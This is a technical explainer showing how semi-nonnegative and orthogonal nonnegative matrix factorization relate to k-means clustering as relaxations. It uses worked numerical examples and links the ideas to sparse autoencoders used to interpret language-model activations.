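# Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization as a relaxation of k-means clustering

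## Background: clustering, matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) approximates each point in a large dataset as a weighted sum of a small set of vectors. The weights cannot be negative, but the vectors may contain negative numbers. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives the method from k-means clustering, an older technique that sorts points into groups and represents each point by the average of its group. Semi-NMF keeps the k-means measure of error but relaxes the rule that each point belongs to exactly one group.

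Sparse autoencoders also use nonnegative weights to combine signed vectors. Researchers use these small neural networks to try to break the internal states of language models into readable pieces. The link between semi-NMF and clustering is therefore relevant to what those pieces are.

### Data as the columns of a matrix

Let X be a matrix with p rows and n columns, where each column xᵢ is one data point, a list of p numbers. Our main example is a language model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector of p numbers for each token through its layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, the components of each layer add their outputs to this vector, which is called the residual stream. If we record the vector at one layer for a million tokens, X has a million columns. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers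 still use for experiments, p is 768.

Activations can be negative, unlike word counts and pixel brightnesses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates. One could therefore rotate the axes, changing many signs, without affecting the computation. Preparing the data can also guarantee mixed signs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) subtract from each activation vector the average of its own entries, then scale the vector to length one. The resulting entries sum to zero, so some must be positive and some negative.

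### k-means clustering

K-means takes a number of clusters K, chosen in advance, and looks for the grouping of the points and the K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that minimize

Σₖ Σ_{i in cluster k} ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²,

the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. For a fixed grouping the best centre is easy to find. The squared distances are smallest where the differences xᵢ − μₖ within the cluster sum to zero, and that happens at the plain average of the cluster's points, its centroid.

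Finding the best grouping is the hard part. The usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from some choice of centres and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each point to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of the points now assigned to it.

Suppose k-means is run on the numbers 0, 2, 10 and 12, with K = 2 and starting centres at 0 and 2. The first assignment puts 0 in one cluster and 2, 10 and 12 in the other, so the centres move to 0 and 8 and the error is 56. Now 2 is closer to 0 than to 8, so it joins the first cluster. The centres move to 1 and 11, the error falls to 4, and the next assignment changes nothing. Neither reassigning points nor moving centres can raise the error, and there are only finitely many groupings, so the algorithm always stops.

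Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, note that Lloyd's algorithm often gets stuck in local optima, and that minimizing the k-means objective exactly is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (2025) gives an example, with five points on a line and two clusters, where Lloyd's algorithm stops at a solution that is not even a local optimum.

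In *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) proved that, for data from two clusters with enough noise and enough dimensions, Lloyd's algorithm will with high probability return almost any grouping it starts from. Each point is included in its own cluster's average, so it pulls that centroid towards itself. When noise dominates, this pull outweighs the real difference between the clusters. Hartigan's algorithm avoids this failure by moving one point at a time and correcting for the pull. The theorem needs a dimension on the order of n³ for n points, whereas activation data usually have far more points than dimensions, so it does not show that k-means fails on language models. It does show that Lloyd's algorithm can return a grouping far from the one that minimizes the k-means objective. Claims that k-means is a special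 case of some factorization are about that objective, not about Lloyd's algorithm.

### Factorization and the signs of its parts

A factorization approximates the data matrix by a product of two smaller matrices, X ≈ FGᵀ. F has p rows and K columns, its basis vectors f₁, …, f_K. G has n rows and K columns. Written out for one data point, the formula is

xᵢ ≈ gᵢ₁f₁ + gᵢ₂f₂ + … + gᵢ_K f_K.

The weights gᵢ₁, …, gᵢ_K form row i of G and are the code of point i. To fit F and G, one minimizes ‖X − FGᵀ‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference.

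With no constraint on F and G, the singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem exactly. It writes X as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where the vectors uₖ are orthogonal to one another, as are the vectors vₖ, and the singular values σₖ run from largest to smallest. The sum of the first K terms is as close to X as any product of two matrices of this size can be, and its error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the mean of the data from every column. It finds the K orthogonal directions that preserve the most variance, and Bandeira and colleagues show that these directions also span the flat K-dimensional surface that fits the points best.

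SVD codes can be positive or negative, so the same basis vector may be added for one point and subtracted for another. This makes it hard to interpret a weight as how much of a basis vector is present. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires both F and G to be nonnegative, so basis vectors can't cancel each other. X must then be nonnegative too, because sums of nonnegative vectors with nonnegative weights have no negative entries. Semi-NMF requires only the codes to be nonnegative, so the basis vectors can have entries of either sign.

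| Method | Data X | Basis vectors F | Codes G |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | any sign | any sign | any sign |
| NMF | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | any sign | nonnegative |

Interpretability researchers who factorize activations mostly choose semi-NMF over NMF because activations have both positive and negative values. For example, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to activations inside the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with K between 100 and 400.

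Ding and colleagues compute semi-NMF by alternating between two steps, much as Lloyd's algorithm does. With G fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best F. With F fixed, a multiplicative rule rescales every entry of G by a nonnegative factor, so no weight can turn negative. They initialize G with the cluster labels from a k-means run and add 0.2 to every entry, because multiplication cannot change a weight that is zero.

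### What a relaxation is

The result of k-means is a matrix factorization in which each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Ding and colleagues obtain semi-NMF by letting the entries of the code take any nonnegative value. This is a relaxation of k-means because it solves the same minimization problem with fewer constraints.

For example, if x must be a whole number, the smallest possible error (x − 2.4)² is 0.16, at x = 2. Allowing x to be any real number lowers the minimum error to 0, at x = 2.4.

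Every k-means solution is also a valid semi-NMF solution, so the lowest possible semi-NMF error is no higher than the lowest possible k-means error. A poor run of a semi-NMF algorithm can still end with a larger error than a good run of k-means.

A relaxed solution need not resemble a solution of the original problem. Bandeira and colleagues use relaxation to divide a network into two groups. They let each node's label be any real number instead of one of two values, which turns a problem that is NP-hard in general into computing an eigenvector. They then threshold the labels to recover two groups, and a theorem bounds how much worse this division can be than the best one. The definition of semi-NMF provides no such guarantee, and how closely its codes and basis vectors resemble a clustering depends on which constraints remain.

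### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while using only a few of its hidden units. Each hidden unit, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, is a latent. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a code g, and a decoder turns the code into an approximation x̂ of the input:

g = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Fg + b

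Each row of E holds the encoder weights for one latent, and column k of F, fₖ, is the decoder direction of latent k. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The bias vectors b and c are also learned. Each entry of c shifts the level at which a latent becomes active, and b moves the origin, so decoder directions describe departures from b. When only latent k is active, the output is b + gₖfₖ, so a comparison with a centroid would have to use this sum rather than fₖ alone.

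The number of nonzero entries in a code is its L0, which researchers usually report as an average over the data. Gradient descent cannot reduce L0 directly, because a small change to a weight almost never changes the count. The standard ReLU autoencoder therefore adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the code's entries, to the squared error. This penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should be strongly active. Training could lower the penalty without making the codes sparser, by shrinking the codes and lengthening the decoder directions to match, so designers typically fix those directions at length one.

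Gao and colleagues set L0 directly with their TopK autoencoder, which keeps the K largest latents for each input, sets the others to zero and is trained on squared error alone. K is the number of latents kept for one input, not the total number in the autoencoder, and is commonly between 32 and 150. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so L0 is fixed only on average and some inputs get more active latents than others.

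If we subtract b from every column of X and collect the codes as the rows of G, the autoencoder approximates the result by FGᵀ. As in semi-NMF, the decoder directions can have any sign and the codes are nonnegative. The ReLU makes the codes nonnegative. In a TopK autoencoder, the largest values are almost always positive, and Gao and colleagues' code applies a ReLU to make sure none are negative.

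Semi-NMF can choose the best nonnegative code for each data point separately, while an autoencoder must compute all its codes with one fixed formula. For the same K and b, and ignoring sparsity, semi-NMF is therefore a relaxation of the autoencoder's reconstruction problem. The autoencoder is faster on new inputs, since each one needs only a single pass through the encoder rather than a new optimization.

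The other difference is the size of K, which is well above p in most SAEs. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Once K exceeds p, suitable basis vectors with nonnegative weights can reproduce any data exactly, so nonnegativity alone no longer restricts the fit, and the limit on L0 has to restrict it instead.

Explained variance measures reconstruction quality as one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared deviation of the data from their mean. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The measure also applies to k-means. For example, the numbers 0, 2, 10 and 12 have a total squared deviation of 104 from their mean of 6. Centroids at 1 and 11 leave a squared error of 4, so they explain about 96% of the variance. A high score is weak evidence that the parts mean anything.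 Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, but would reveal no structure.

### Directions or averages

Researchers interpret a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an automated version in which a language model compares texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that do not, then proposes a concept. Early results included latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. The same procedure would work on k-means clusters, whose members also have something in common, so researchers cannot tell from a convincing label alone what kind of object the latent is.

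Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis. But in *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) describe the sparse autoencoder as a generalization of a "k-means autoencoder", which outputs the centroid of whichever region the input falls in.

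Suppose every data point is a, b or a + b, where a and b are linearly independent vectors. An additive description needs two basis vectors and uses both for a + b. K-means with three clusters also reproduces the data perfectly, but it stores a + b as a third centroid, and its codes don't record that this cluster shares a with the first. An autoencoder can find the additive description with two latents active at once, but not with only one.

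If each input is described by one latent or very few, a latent may be either a direction that adds to others or the average of a group of inputs. The difference matters to anyone who interprets latents as concepts the model uses. Adding a direction for Arabic text to an unrelated activation, or subtracting it from one, could change little besides the language. The average of many activations on Arabic text also contains whatever else those tokens tend to share, such as subject matter or position in the sentence. Subtracting the average would remove all of that too, so a researcher could not attribute a resulting change in the model's behaviour to the language.

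## k-means as a factorization with one-hot codes

When every code is one-hot, the product FGᵀ simply copies basis vectors. If point i belongs to cluster 3, row i of G has a 1 in column 3 and zeros elsewhere, so the weighted sum that approximates xᵢ reduces to f₃. Column i of X − FGᵀ is then xᵢ − f₃. Since ‖X − FGᵀ‖² adds up the squared lengths of these columns,

‖X − FGᵀ‖² = Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ‖xᵢ − fₖ‖².

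On the right-hand side, gᵢₖ selects each point's squared distance to the vector that represents its cluster. The sum of these squared distances is the k-means objective.

Bauckhage (2015), in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization*, wrote out a full proof because most papers state the result without deriving it. The proof expands both sides into the same three terms:

tr(XᵀX) − 2 tr(XᵀFGᵀ) + Σₖ nₖ‖fₖ‖².

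Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and nₖ is the number of points in cluster k. The term tr(XᵀX) is the sum of the squared lengths of all the data points. The last term in the expansion of the matrix side is tr(FGᵀGFᵀ), which simplifies because GᵀG is diagonal. Two different columns of a one-hot G never have a 1 in the same row, so their inner product is zero, and the inner product of column k with itself is nₖ.

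### The best basis vectors are the cluster means

The identity holds for any F. For a fixed grouping the best centres are the cluster averages, and least squares gives the same result in matrix form. With G fixed, setting the derivative of the error with respect to F to zero gives

−2XG + 2FGᵀG = 0, so F = XG(GᵀG)⁻¹.

Column k of XG is the sum of the points in cluster k. Multiplying by (GᵀG)⁻¹ divides that sum by nₖ, so column k of F is the cluster's centroid, cₖ. If cluster k is empty, nₖ is zero and the inverse does not exist, but then fₖ has no effect on the error.

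*Clustering n objects* (1989), a psychometrics paper, reached the same conclusion before anyone linked clustering to nonnegative factorization. It represents objects as points in space and restricts them to k locations. Each location must then be the centroid of the objects assigned to it, and the paper fits the groups by alternating least squares.

For example, six points in the plane can be split into K = 2 clusters. Cluster A contains (2, −1), (4, −1) and (3, −4), and cluster B contains (−3, 1), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2). The columns of XG are the cluster sums, (9, −6) and (−6, 6). Both diagonal entries of GᵀG are 3, so dividing the sums by 3 gives the centroids (3, −2) and (−2, 2).

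| Point | Code | Column of FGᵀ | Difference | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| (4, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (3, −4) | (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (0, −2) | 4 |
| (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| (−1, 3) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (−2, 2) | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The total error is 12, and no other division of these points into two clusters has a smaller one.

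### The error without the distances

Substituting the best F back into the objective removes F from the problem. Since FGᵀG = XG, the middle term of the expansion equals −2Σₖ nₖ‖cₖ‖², and the last term cancels half of it. What remains is

error = tr(XᵀX) − Σₖ nₖ‖cₖ‖².

The squared lengths of the six points are 5, 17, 25, 10, 10 and 8, which add up to 75. The centroids have squared lengths 13 and 8, so the sum to subtract is 3 × 13 + 3 × 8 = 63. The error is 75 − 63 = 12, as before.

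tr(XᵀX) depends only on the data, so minimizing the error means maximizing Σₖ nₖ‖cₖ‖². This sum depends on how far the centroids are from the origin, but the choice of origin doesn't affect the grouping, because moving every point by the same vector changes tr(XᵀX) and Σₖ nₖ‖cₖ‖² by the same amount, whatever the clusters are.

The approximation can also be written without F, as XP with P = G(GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ. The entry of P for two points is 1/nₖ if both are in cluster k and zero if they are in different clusters, so multiplying X by P replaces every point with the mean of its cluster. If no cluster is empty, P is an orthogonal projection of rank K. *Dimensionality Reduction for k-Means Clustering and Low Rank Approximation* (2014) uses this form to treat k-means as a constrained low-rank approximation. The constraint is that P must project onto a subspace spanned by the columns of a cluster indicator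 matrix, whereas SVD allows any K-dimensional subspace.

### Lloyd's algorithm as alternating minimization

Each of the two steps of Lloyd's algorithm minimizes ‖X − FGᵀ‖² over one factor while holding the other fixed. With F fixed, the error of point i depends only on row i of G, and the best of the K possible one-hot rows selects the nearest basis vector. With G fixed, the columns of the best F are the cluster means.

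Here is a run on the six points from a poor start, with centres at (3, −4) and (2, −1):

| Factor updated | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| G | (3, −4) is alone, the other five points are together | 83 |
| F | centres at (3, −4) and (0, 0.8) | 46.8 |
| G | (4, −1) joins (3, −4) | 37.56 |
| F | centres at (3.5, −2.5) and (−1, 1.25) | 27.75 |
| G | (2, −1) joins them | 18.19 |
| F | centres at (3, −2) and (−2, 2) | 12 |

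The next update of G changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

*A Unified Matrix Factorization Framework for Classical and Robust Clustering* (Majumdar, 2025) restates in these terms the proof that the algorithm always stops. There are only finitely many possible groupings, one for each of the Kⁿ one-hot matrices G (64 in our example). The paper calls the end point a local minimum, but the proof shows only that changing F alone or G alone cannot reduce the error. This is a weaker condition, as the earlier example of five points on a line shows.

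The least-squares step of semi-NMF is this same update of F, so its algorithm differs from Lloyd's only in how it updates G.

### Relaxing the cluster indicators

Early work on the link relaxed the error formula above, from which F has already disappeared. Divide column k of G by √nₖ and call the result H. Its columns are orthogonal and have length one, so HᵀH = I, and the error becomes

tr(XᵀX) − tr(HᵀXᵀXH).

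*Spectral Relaxation for K-means Clustering* (Zha, He and colleagues, 2001) derives this form and then lets H be any matrix with HᵀH = I, dropping the requirement that its entries describe clusters. The K leading eigenvectors of XᵀX give an exact solution to the relaxed problem. The error of this solution equals that of the SVD truncated to K terms, and no k-means solution can have a lower error.

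Kim and Park (2008) point out in *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Clustering* that the factorization gives the same bound in one line. With K clusters, FGᵀ has rank at most K, so its error cannot be lower than that of the rank-K truncated SVD.

Zha and colleagues compared the bound with actual clusterings of 250 newsgroup messages, 50 from each of five groups. Accuracy is the share of messages placed in the right newsgroup, after matching clusters to newsgroups.

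| Grouping | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k-means on the message vectors | 228.84 | 57.6% |
| k-means on the eigenvector coordinates | 223.90 | 83.6% |
| Clusters read off the eigenvectors by a QR decomposition | 224.11 | 86.8% |
| True newsgroups | 224.40 | 100% |
| Lower bound | 219.03 | – |

The gap of about 2% between the bound and the smallest error in the table understates how far the relaxation is from clustering. Each message vector has length one, so tr(XᵀX) is 250. The best of these groupings removes about 26 of this, while the relaxed solution removes 31. The true newsgroups have a larger error than two of the imperfect groupings, so even a perfect minimizer of the k-means objective would not have recovered them.

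Ding and He (2004) tightened the bound in *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* by subtracting the mean of the data. The centroids' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by cluster size, sum to zero, so the K deviations span at most K − 1 dimensions. The k-means error therefore cannot be lower than the error of PCA with K − 1 components. For the six points, the best line through their mean leaves an error of about 8.35, compared with 12 for the best clustering. In Ding and He's experiments on gene expression and newsgroup data, the new bounds were within 0.5–1.5% of the optimal values.

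Eigenvectors are hard to read as cluster memberships because their entries can be negative and a point can have several large ones. Zha and colleagues therefore needed a further step to recover clusters. *Nonnegative Lagrangian Relaxation of K-Means and Spectral Clustering* (Ding, He and Simon, 2005) instead keeps the indicators nonnegative so that their entries can be read as probabilities of belonging to each cluster.

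The same year, the three authors connected this idea to NMF in *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and Spectral Clustering*. Let W = XᵀX. When HᵀH = I,

‖W − HHᵀ‖² = ‖W‖² − 2 tr(HᵀWH) + K,

so maximizing the trace is the same as finding the best approximation W ≈ HHᵀ. They then dropped the orthogonality condition and kept H nonnegative. The word "equivalence" in the title applies before that step. Afterwards the last term is ‖HᵀH‖² rather than the constant K, and the factorization is a relaxation.

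An extended version, *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2008), describes what prompted the work. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, who popularized NMF, had emphasized that its basis vectors capture parts of objects, such as a nose or an eye, and had contrasted it with clustering. When Ding, He and their co-authors ran NMF on photographs of faces and handwritten digits, many basis vectors looked like whole faces or digits, and so resembled cluster representatives more than parts.

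### Signed basis vectors and nonnegative codes

Images and word counts are nonnegative, and so are their averages. Türkmen (2015) explains in *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* that, for such data, the centroids can serve as the basis vectors of an ordinary NMF and the memberships as its codes. This no longer works when the data have mixed signs, because the centroids can then have negative entries.

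In our example, both centroids have a negative coordinate. If F had to be nonnegative, the best vectors for the same two clusters would be (3, 0) and (0, 2). Moving a cluster's representative away from its centroid increases the error by nₖ times the squared distance moved. Here the increase is 3 × 4 = 12 for each cluster, so the total error would rise from 12 to 36.

Codes are 0 or 1 whatever the signs of the data, because a point is either in a cluster or not. Allowing a code of −1 would let one basis vector represent two opposite groups. For example, if the only basis vector is (2.5, −2) and the code is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, the error is 13.5. This is barely worse than k-means with two clusters, but only the sign of the code separates the two groups.

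In k-means, F typically has mixed signs while G is nonnegative. Ding, Li and Jordan (2010) use this asymmetry to motivate semi-NMF, which also leaves the signs of F unrestricted and requires G to be nonnegative.

### From zeros and ones to any nonnegative weight

Ding, Li and Jordan relax the entries of G in two stages, from {0, 1} to the interval (0, 1) and then to (0, ∞). They write open intervals, but semi-NMF also allows weights of exactly zero, so one-hot codes remain permitted solutions. The relaxation also drops the condition that each code sum to 1.

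To see the effect on the six points, we can keep the centroids (3, −2) and (−2, 2) as basis vectors and find the best code for each point under each rule:

| Allowed codes | Error with the centroids fixed |
|---|---|
| One-hot | 12 |
| Any weights from 0 to 1 | 9.92 |
| Any nonnegative weights | 4.77 |

If the weights can take any nonnegative values, four of the six points are reproduced exactly. One of them is (4, −1), which equals 3 × (3, −2) + 2.5 × (−2, 2). This point belongs to cluster A, yet its code has a large weight on the centroid of B. The two centroids point in nearly opposite directions, so their weighted contributions mostly cancel. A large weight therefore no longer shows that a point is near the corresponding centroid.

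If F can change too, limiting the weights in G to at most 1 does not affect the lowest possible error. Dividing a column of G by its largest entry and multiplying the matching basis vector by the same number leaves FGᵀ unchanged, so any semi-NMF solution can be rewritten with weights between 0 and 1. Semi-NMF can achieve a lower error than k-means because it lets a point use several basis vectors and lets weights differ between points.

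Ding, Li and Jordan relax the matrix form of the objective, ‖X − FGᵀ‖². For one-hot codes, this equals the weighted sum of squared distances Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ‖xᵢ − fₖ‖², but for other codes the two can differ. Suppose a data point is the number 0, the basis vectors are −1 and 1, and the code is (½, ½). The matrix error is 0 because the two halves cancel, while the weighted sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Relaxing the weighted sum, while keeping the weights nonnegative and summing to 1, would not lower its minimum, since it would still be best to put all the weight on the nearest basis vector. Relaxing the matrix form allows basis vectors to combine before the error is measured, so the method can approximate a data point by a sum of components instead of a single representative.

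Once codes overlap, the basis vectors need not be averages either. The formula F = XG(GᵀG)⁻¹ still holds, but GᵀG is no longer diagonal and its inverse has negative entries, so a basis vector can be a combination of data points with some negative weights. The factorization also depends on the choice of origin. In k-means, shifting all the data by a vector t shifts every centroid by t, because each code sums to 1. When the sums vary from point to point, shifting the basis vectors by t shifts different approximations by different amounts.

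Kim and Park similarly point out that the basis vectors of ordinary NMF are not necessarily centroids, and that it does not force each point into one cluster. They add a penalty that favours codes with few nonzero entries, so that a point's largest weight can again indicate its cluster. They tested the method on artificial nonnegative data with 1,000 points in 500 dimensions and clearly separated clusters. With 12 clusters, k-means found the correct grouping in none of 100 runs, plain NMF in 68 and the penalized version in all 100. With 30 clusters, plain NMF succeeded 8 times and the penalized version 10 times. A relaxation can thus help find a clustering that Lloyd's algorithm misses, even though the relaxed objective no longer requires a clustering.

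Requiring the columns of G to be orthogonal also restores the link with clustering. Ding, Li and Jordan state a theorem that semi-NMF with this condition is still a relaxation of k-means.

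## Orthogonal nonnegative codes: clustering by direction

Orthogonal semi-NMF is the factorization X ≈ FGᵀ with G nonnegative and GᵀG = I, so each column of G has length one and any two columns have inner product zero. According to Theorem 10 in the paper by Ding, Li and Jordan, semi-NMF, ordinary NMF and three related methods are all relaxations of k-means when G is orthogonal.

### The theorem and its proof

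The proof first shows that each code has at most one nonzero entry. The columns of G are orthogonal, so the inner product Σᵢ gᵢₖgᵢₗ of two different columns k and l is zero. Since G is also nonnegative, no term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero. No data point can therefore have a positive weight on both fₖ and fₗ. Both conditions are needed for this result. For example, the columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal, but both rows of the matrix they form have two nonzero entries.

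When GᵀG = I, the least-squares formula F = XG(GᵀG)⁻¹ reduces to F = XG. Substituting this for F makes the error tr(XᵀX) − tr(GᵀXᵀXG), as it was for the rescaled one-hot codes in the previous section. The best G therefore maximizes tr(GᵀXᵀXG). One proof can cover several methods because each column of XG is a sum of data points with nonnegative weights. If X is nonnegative, so is XG, and the sign constraint that ordinary NMF places on F has no effect.

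This maximization is not identical to k-means, even with the constraint G ≥ 0. Ding, Li and Jordan end their proof by remarking that the two are known to be identical, but their formula for the maximization lists only the constraint GᵀG = I. Without G ≥ 0, the solution would be the eigenvectors that Zha and colleagues obtained in 2001.

The theorem is correct, because a relaxation only has to include every k-means solution with the same error. The rescaled one-hot codes of any k-means solution are nonnegative and satisfy GᵀG = I, so orthogonal semi-NMF can always match the k-means error. The two problems are not identical, because many nonnegative orthogonal G do not correspond to a k-means solution with the same error.

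### Unequal weights within a cluster

In a rescaled one-hot matrix, all the nonzero entries of column k equal 1/√nₖ. Orthogonality requires only that their squares sum to 1. For a cluster of two points, the rescaled one-hot entries are both about 0.71, but orthogonality also allows 0.6 and 0.8.

To see how this freedom lowers the error, let Xₖ be the matrix whose columns are the points in cluster k, and let wₖ be the list of their weights. The trace then splits into one term per cluster:

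tr(GᵀXᵀXG) = Σₖ ‖Xₖwₖ‖².

With equal weights, ‖Xₖwₖ‖² is nₖ‖cₖ‖², where cₖ is the centroid of cluster k, and k-means maximizes the sum of these terms over all clusters. Orthogonal semi-NMF can instead choose a nonnegative unit vector wₖ that maximizes ‖Xₖwₖ‖².

With K = 2, orthogonal semi-NMF can exactly reproduce the points (1, 0), (2, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 10). It uses one basis vector per axis, (√105, 0) and (0, √105), and gives the three points on each axis weights of 1/√105, 2/√105 and 10/√105.

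If k-means puts (1, 0), (2, 0) and (10, 0) in one cluster, it has to represent them by a single point, (4.33, 0), which is far from all three.

| Method | Grouping | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal semi-NMF | one cluster per axis | 0 |
| k-means | one cluster per axis | 97.3 |
| k-means | (10, 0) alone, the other five together | 74.4 |

The last row is the best k-means solution, although isolating (0, 10) would be equally good. The centroid of the five remaining points is (0.6, 2.6), which lies on neither axis. With three clusters, k-means isolates both long points but still puts the four short ones together, for an error of 5.5. It needs a fourth cluster to stop mixing points from different axes. The two methods therefore differ in how they group the points as well as in the size of the error.

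### The condition that restores k-means

Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*, set out the difference as two conditions. In the notation used here, they are:

- (c1) the entry gᵢₖ is 1/√nₖ if point i is in cluster k, and 0 otherwise;
- (c2) GᵀG = I and G ≥ 0.

Condition (c1) implies (c2), but the converse is false. Under (c1), the factorization is k-means, and each basis vector is √nₖ times a centroid. Under (c2), it is a relaxation of k-means. Pompili and colleagues prove that this relaxation is equivalent to grouping points by angle when the data are nonnegative.

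Prasad and Hanasusanto (2018), in *Improved Conic Reformulations for K-means Clustering*, found a single equation that closes the gap:

GGᵀ1 = 1,

where 1 is a column of n ones. Suppose point i has its nonzero weight in column k, and let sₖ be the sum of that column. Entry i of GGᵀ1 is gᵢₖsₖ, so the equation forces gᵢₖ = 1/sₖ. Every point in the cluster then has the same weight, and since the column has length one, that weight is 1/√nₖ. The equation also excludes codes made up entirely of zeros, because the corresponding entry of GGᵀ1 would be 0 rather than 1. Prasad and Hanasusanto show that the equivalence with k-means also holds when the data contain negative numbers.

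Since F = XG, XGGᵀ approximates the data, so each point's approximation is a weighted sum of data points. The equation GGᵀ1 = 1 makes the weights sum to 1, so each approximation is a weighted average and the choice of origin doesn't matter, just as in k-means. Orthogonal semi-NMF lacks this constraint, so its error depends on the origin. If we add (10, 10) to each of the six points on the axes, the lowest error with orthogonal codes rises from 0 to about 30.7, while the k-means error stays at 74.4.

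Prasad and Hanasusanto present their result as a correction of Ding, He and Simon (2005) and Li and Ding (2006), *The Relationships Among Various Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering*, which both claimed that orthogonal NMF and k-means are equivalent. As Prasad and Hanasusanto understand them, these papers prove only one of the two implications that an equivalence needs. Prasad and Hanasusanto do not name the paper that contains Theorem 10. The theorem's statement needs no correction, but the last line of its proof repeats the claim of equivalence.

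In the extended version of the 2005 paper, Ding, He and colleagues begin with cluster indicators whose nonzero entries are all 1/√nₖ, which satisfy HᵀH = I. They then write k-means as a maximization over all nonnegative H with HᵀH = I, which drops the condition that the nonzero entries within each cluster be equal.

A later theorem in the same paper describes orthogonal NMF as identical to k-means. Its proof uses two additional assumptions: the data are scaled so that the entries of each data point sum to 1, and the entries of each code must also sum to 1. A code with a single nonzero entry and a sum of 1 must be one-hot. Without the requirement on the codes' sums, orthogonality would not be enough to make the two methods equivalent.

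The difference also affects what one can prove about algorithms. Charikar and Hu (2021), in *Approximation Algorithms for Orthogonal Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, make the same objection to another paper, which Ding published with other co-authors in 2006. They point out that its argument does not turn an algorithm with a guarantee for k-means into one with the same guarantee for orthogonal NMF, or the reverse.

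Charikar and Hu give their own reduction to weighted k-means for nonnegative data. They scale every point to length one, weight it by its original squared length, run weighted k-means, and then refit the size of each code. If the k-means algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor r of the lowest possible error, their method comes within a factor 2r for orthogonal NMF.

The proof of the factor of 2 uses the inequality 1 − cos²θ ≥ 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between a point and its basis vector. The inequality holds for angles up to 90°, the largest angle possible between two nonnegative vectors. Activations can have mixed signs, which allows larger angles, so the proof does not apply to them.

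*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization through Cone Collapse*, a 2025 paper on clustering, loosely describes orthogonal NMF as equivalent to k-means or spectral clustering "under suitable conditions". For k-means, the condition is that all points in a cluster have the same weight.

### Assigning points when the data have mixed signs

Orthogonal factorization does not require nonnegative data. *Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2024) defines the problem with no sign constraint on the data or the basis vectors, and notes that the best basis vectors are nonnegative whenever the data are. If the data have mixed signs, some points may be at more than 90° to every basis vector, so we need to rederive the assignment rule.

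We first rescale the two factors, without changing FGᵀ, so that every basis vector has length one and the weights in G hold the magnitudes. The columns of G no longer have length one, but each code still has at most one nonzero entry. We call this a one-entry code.

Suppose we approximate a point x by gf, where f has length one and g cannot be negative. The error is

‖x − gf‖² = ‖x‖² − 2g fᵀx + g².

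Without the sign constraint, the minimum would be at g = fᵀx. If fᵀx is negative, the error grows as g increases from zero, so the best allowed weight is zero. In general,

g = max(0, fᵀx),

and the remaining error is ‖x‖² − max(0, fᵀx)². To minimize it, x should go to the basis vector with the largest positive inner product.

All the basis vectors have length one, so the vector with the largest inner product with x is the one at the smallest angle to x. If that angle, θ, is below 90°, the remaining error is ‖x‖² sin²θ. Fernsel and Maaß (2021), in *Regularized Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means Clustering*, derive this squared distance from the alternating updates of orthogonal NMF. It replaces the squared Euclidean distance used in k-means. Multiplying x by 10 changes its weight but not its cluster, whereas in k-means the longer point might be closer to a different centroid.

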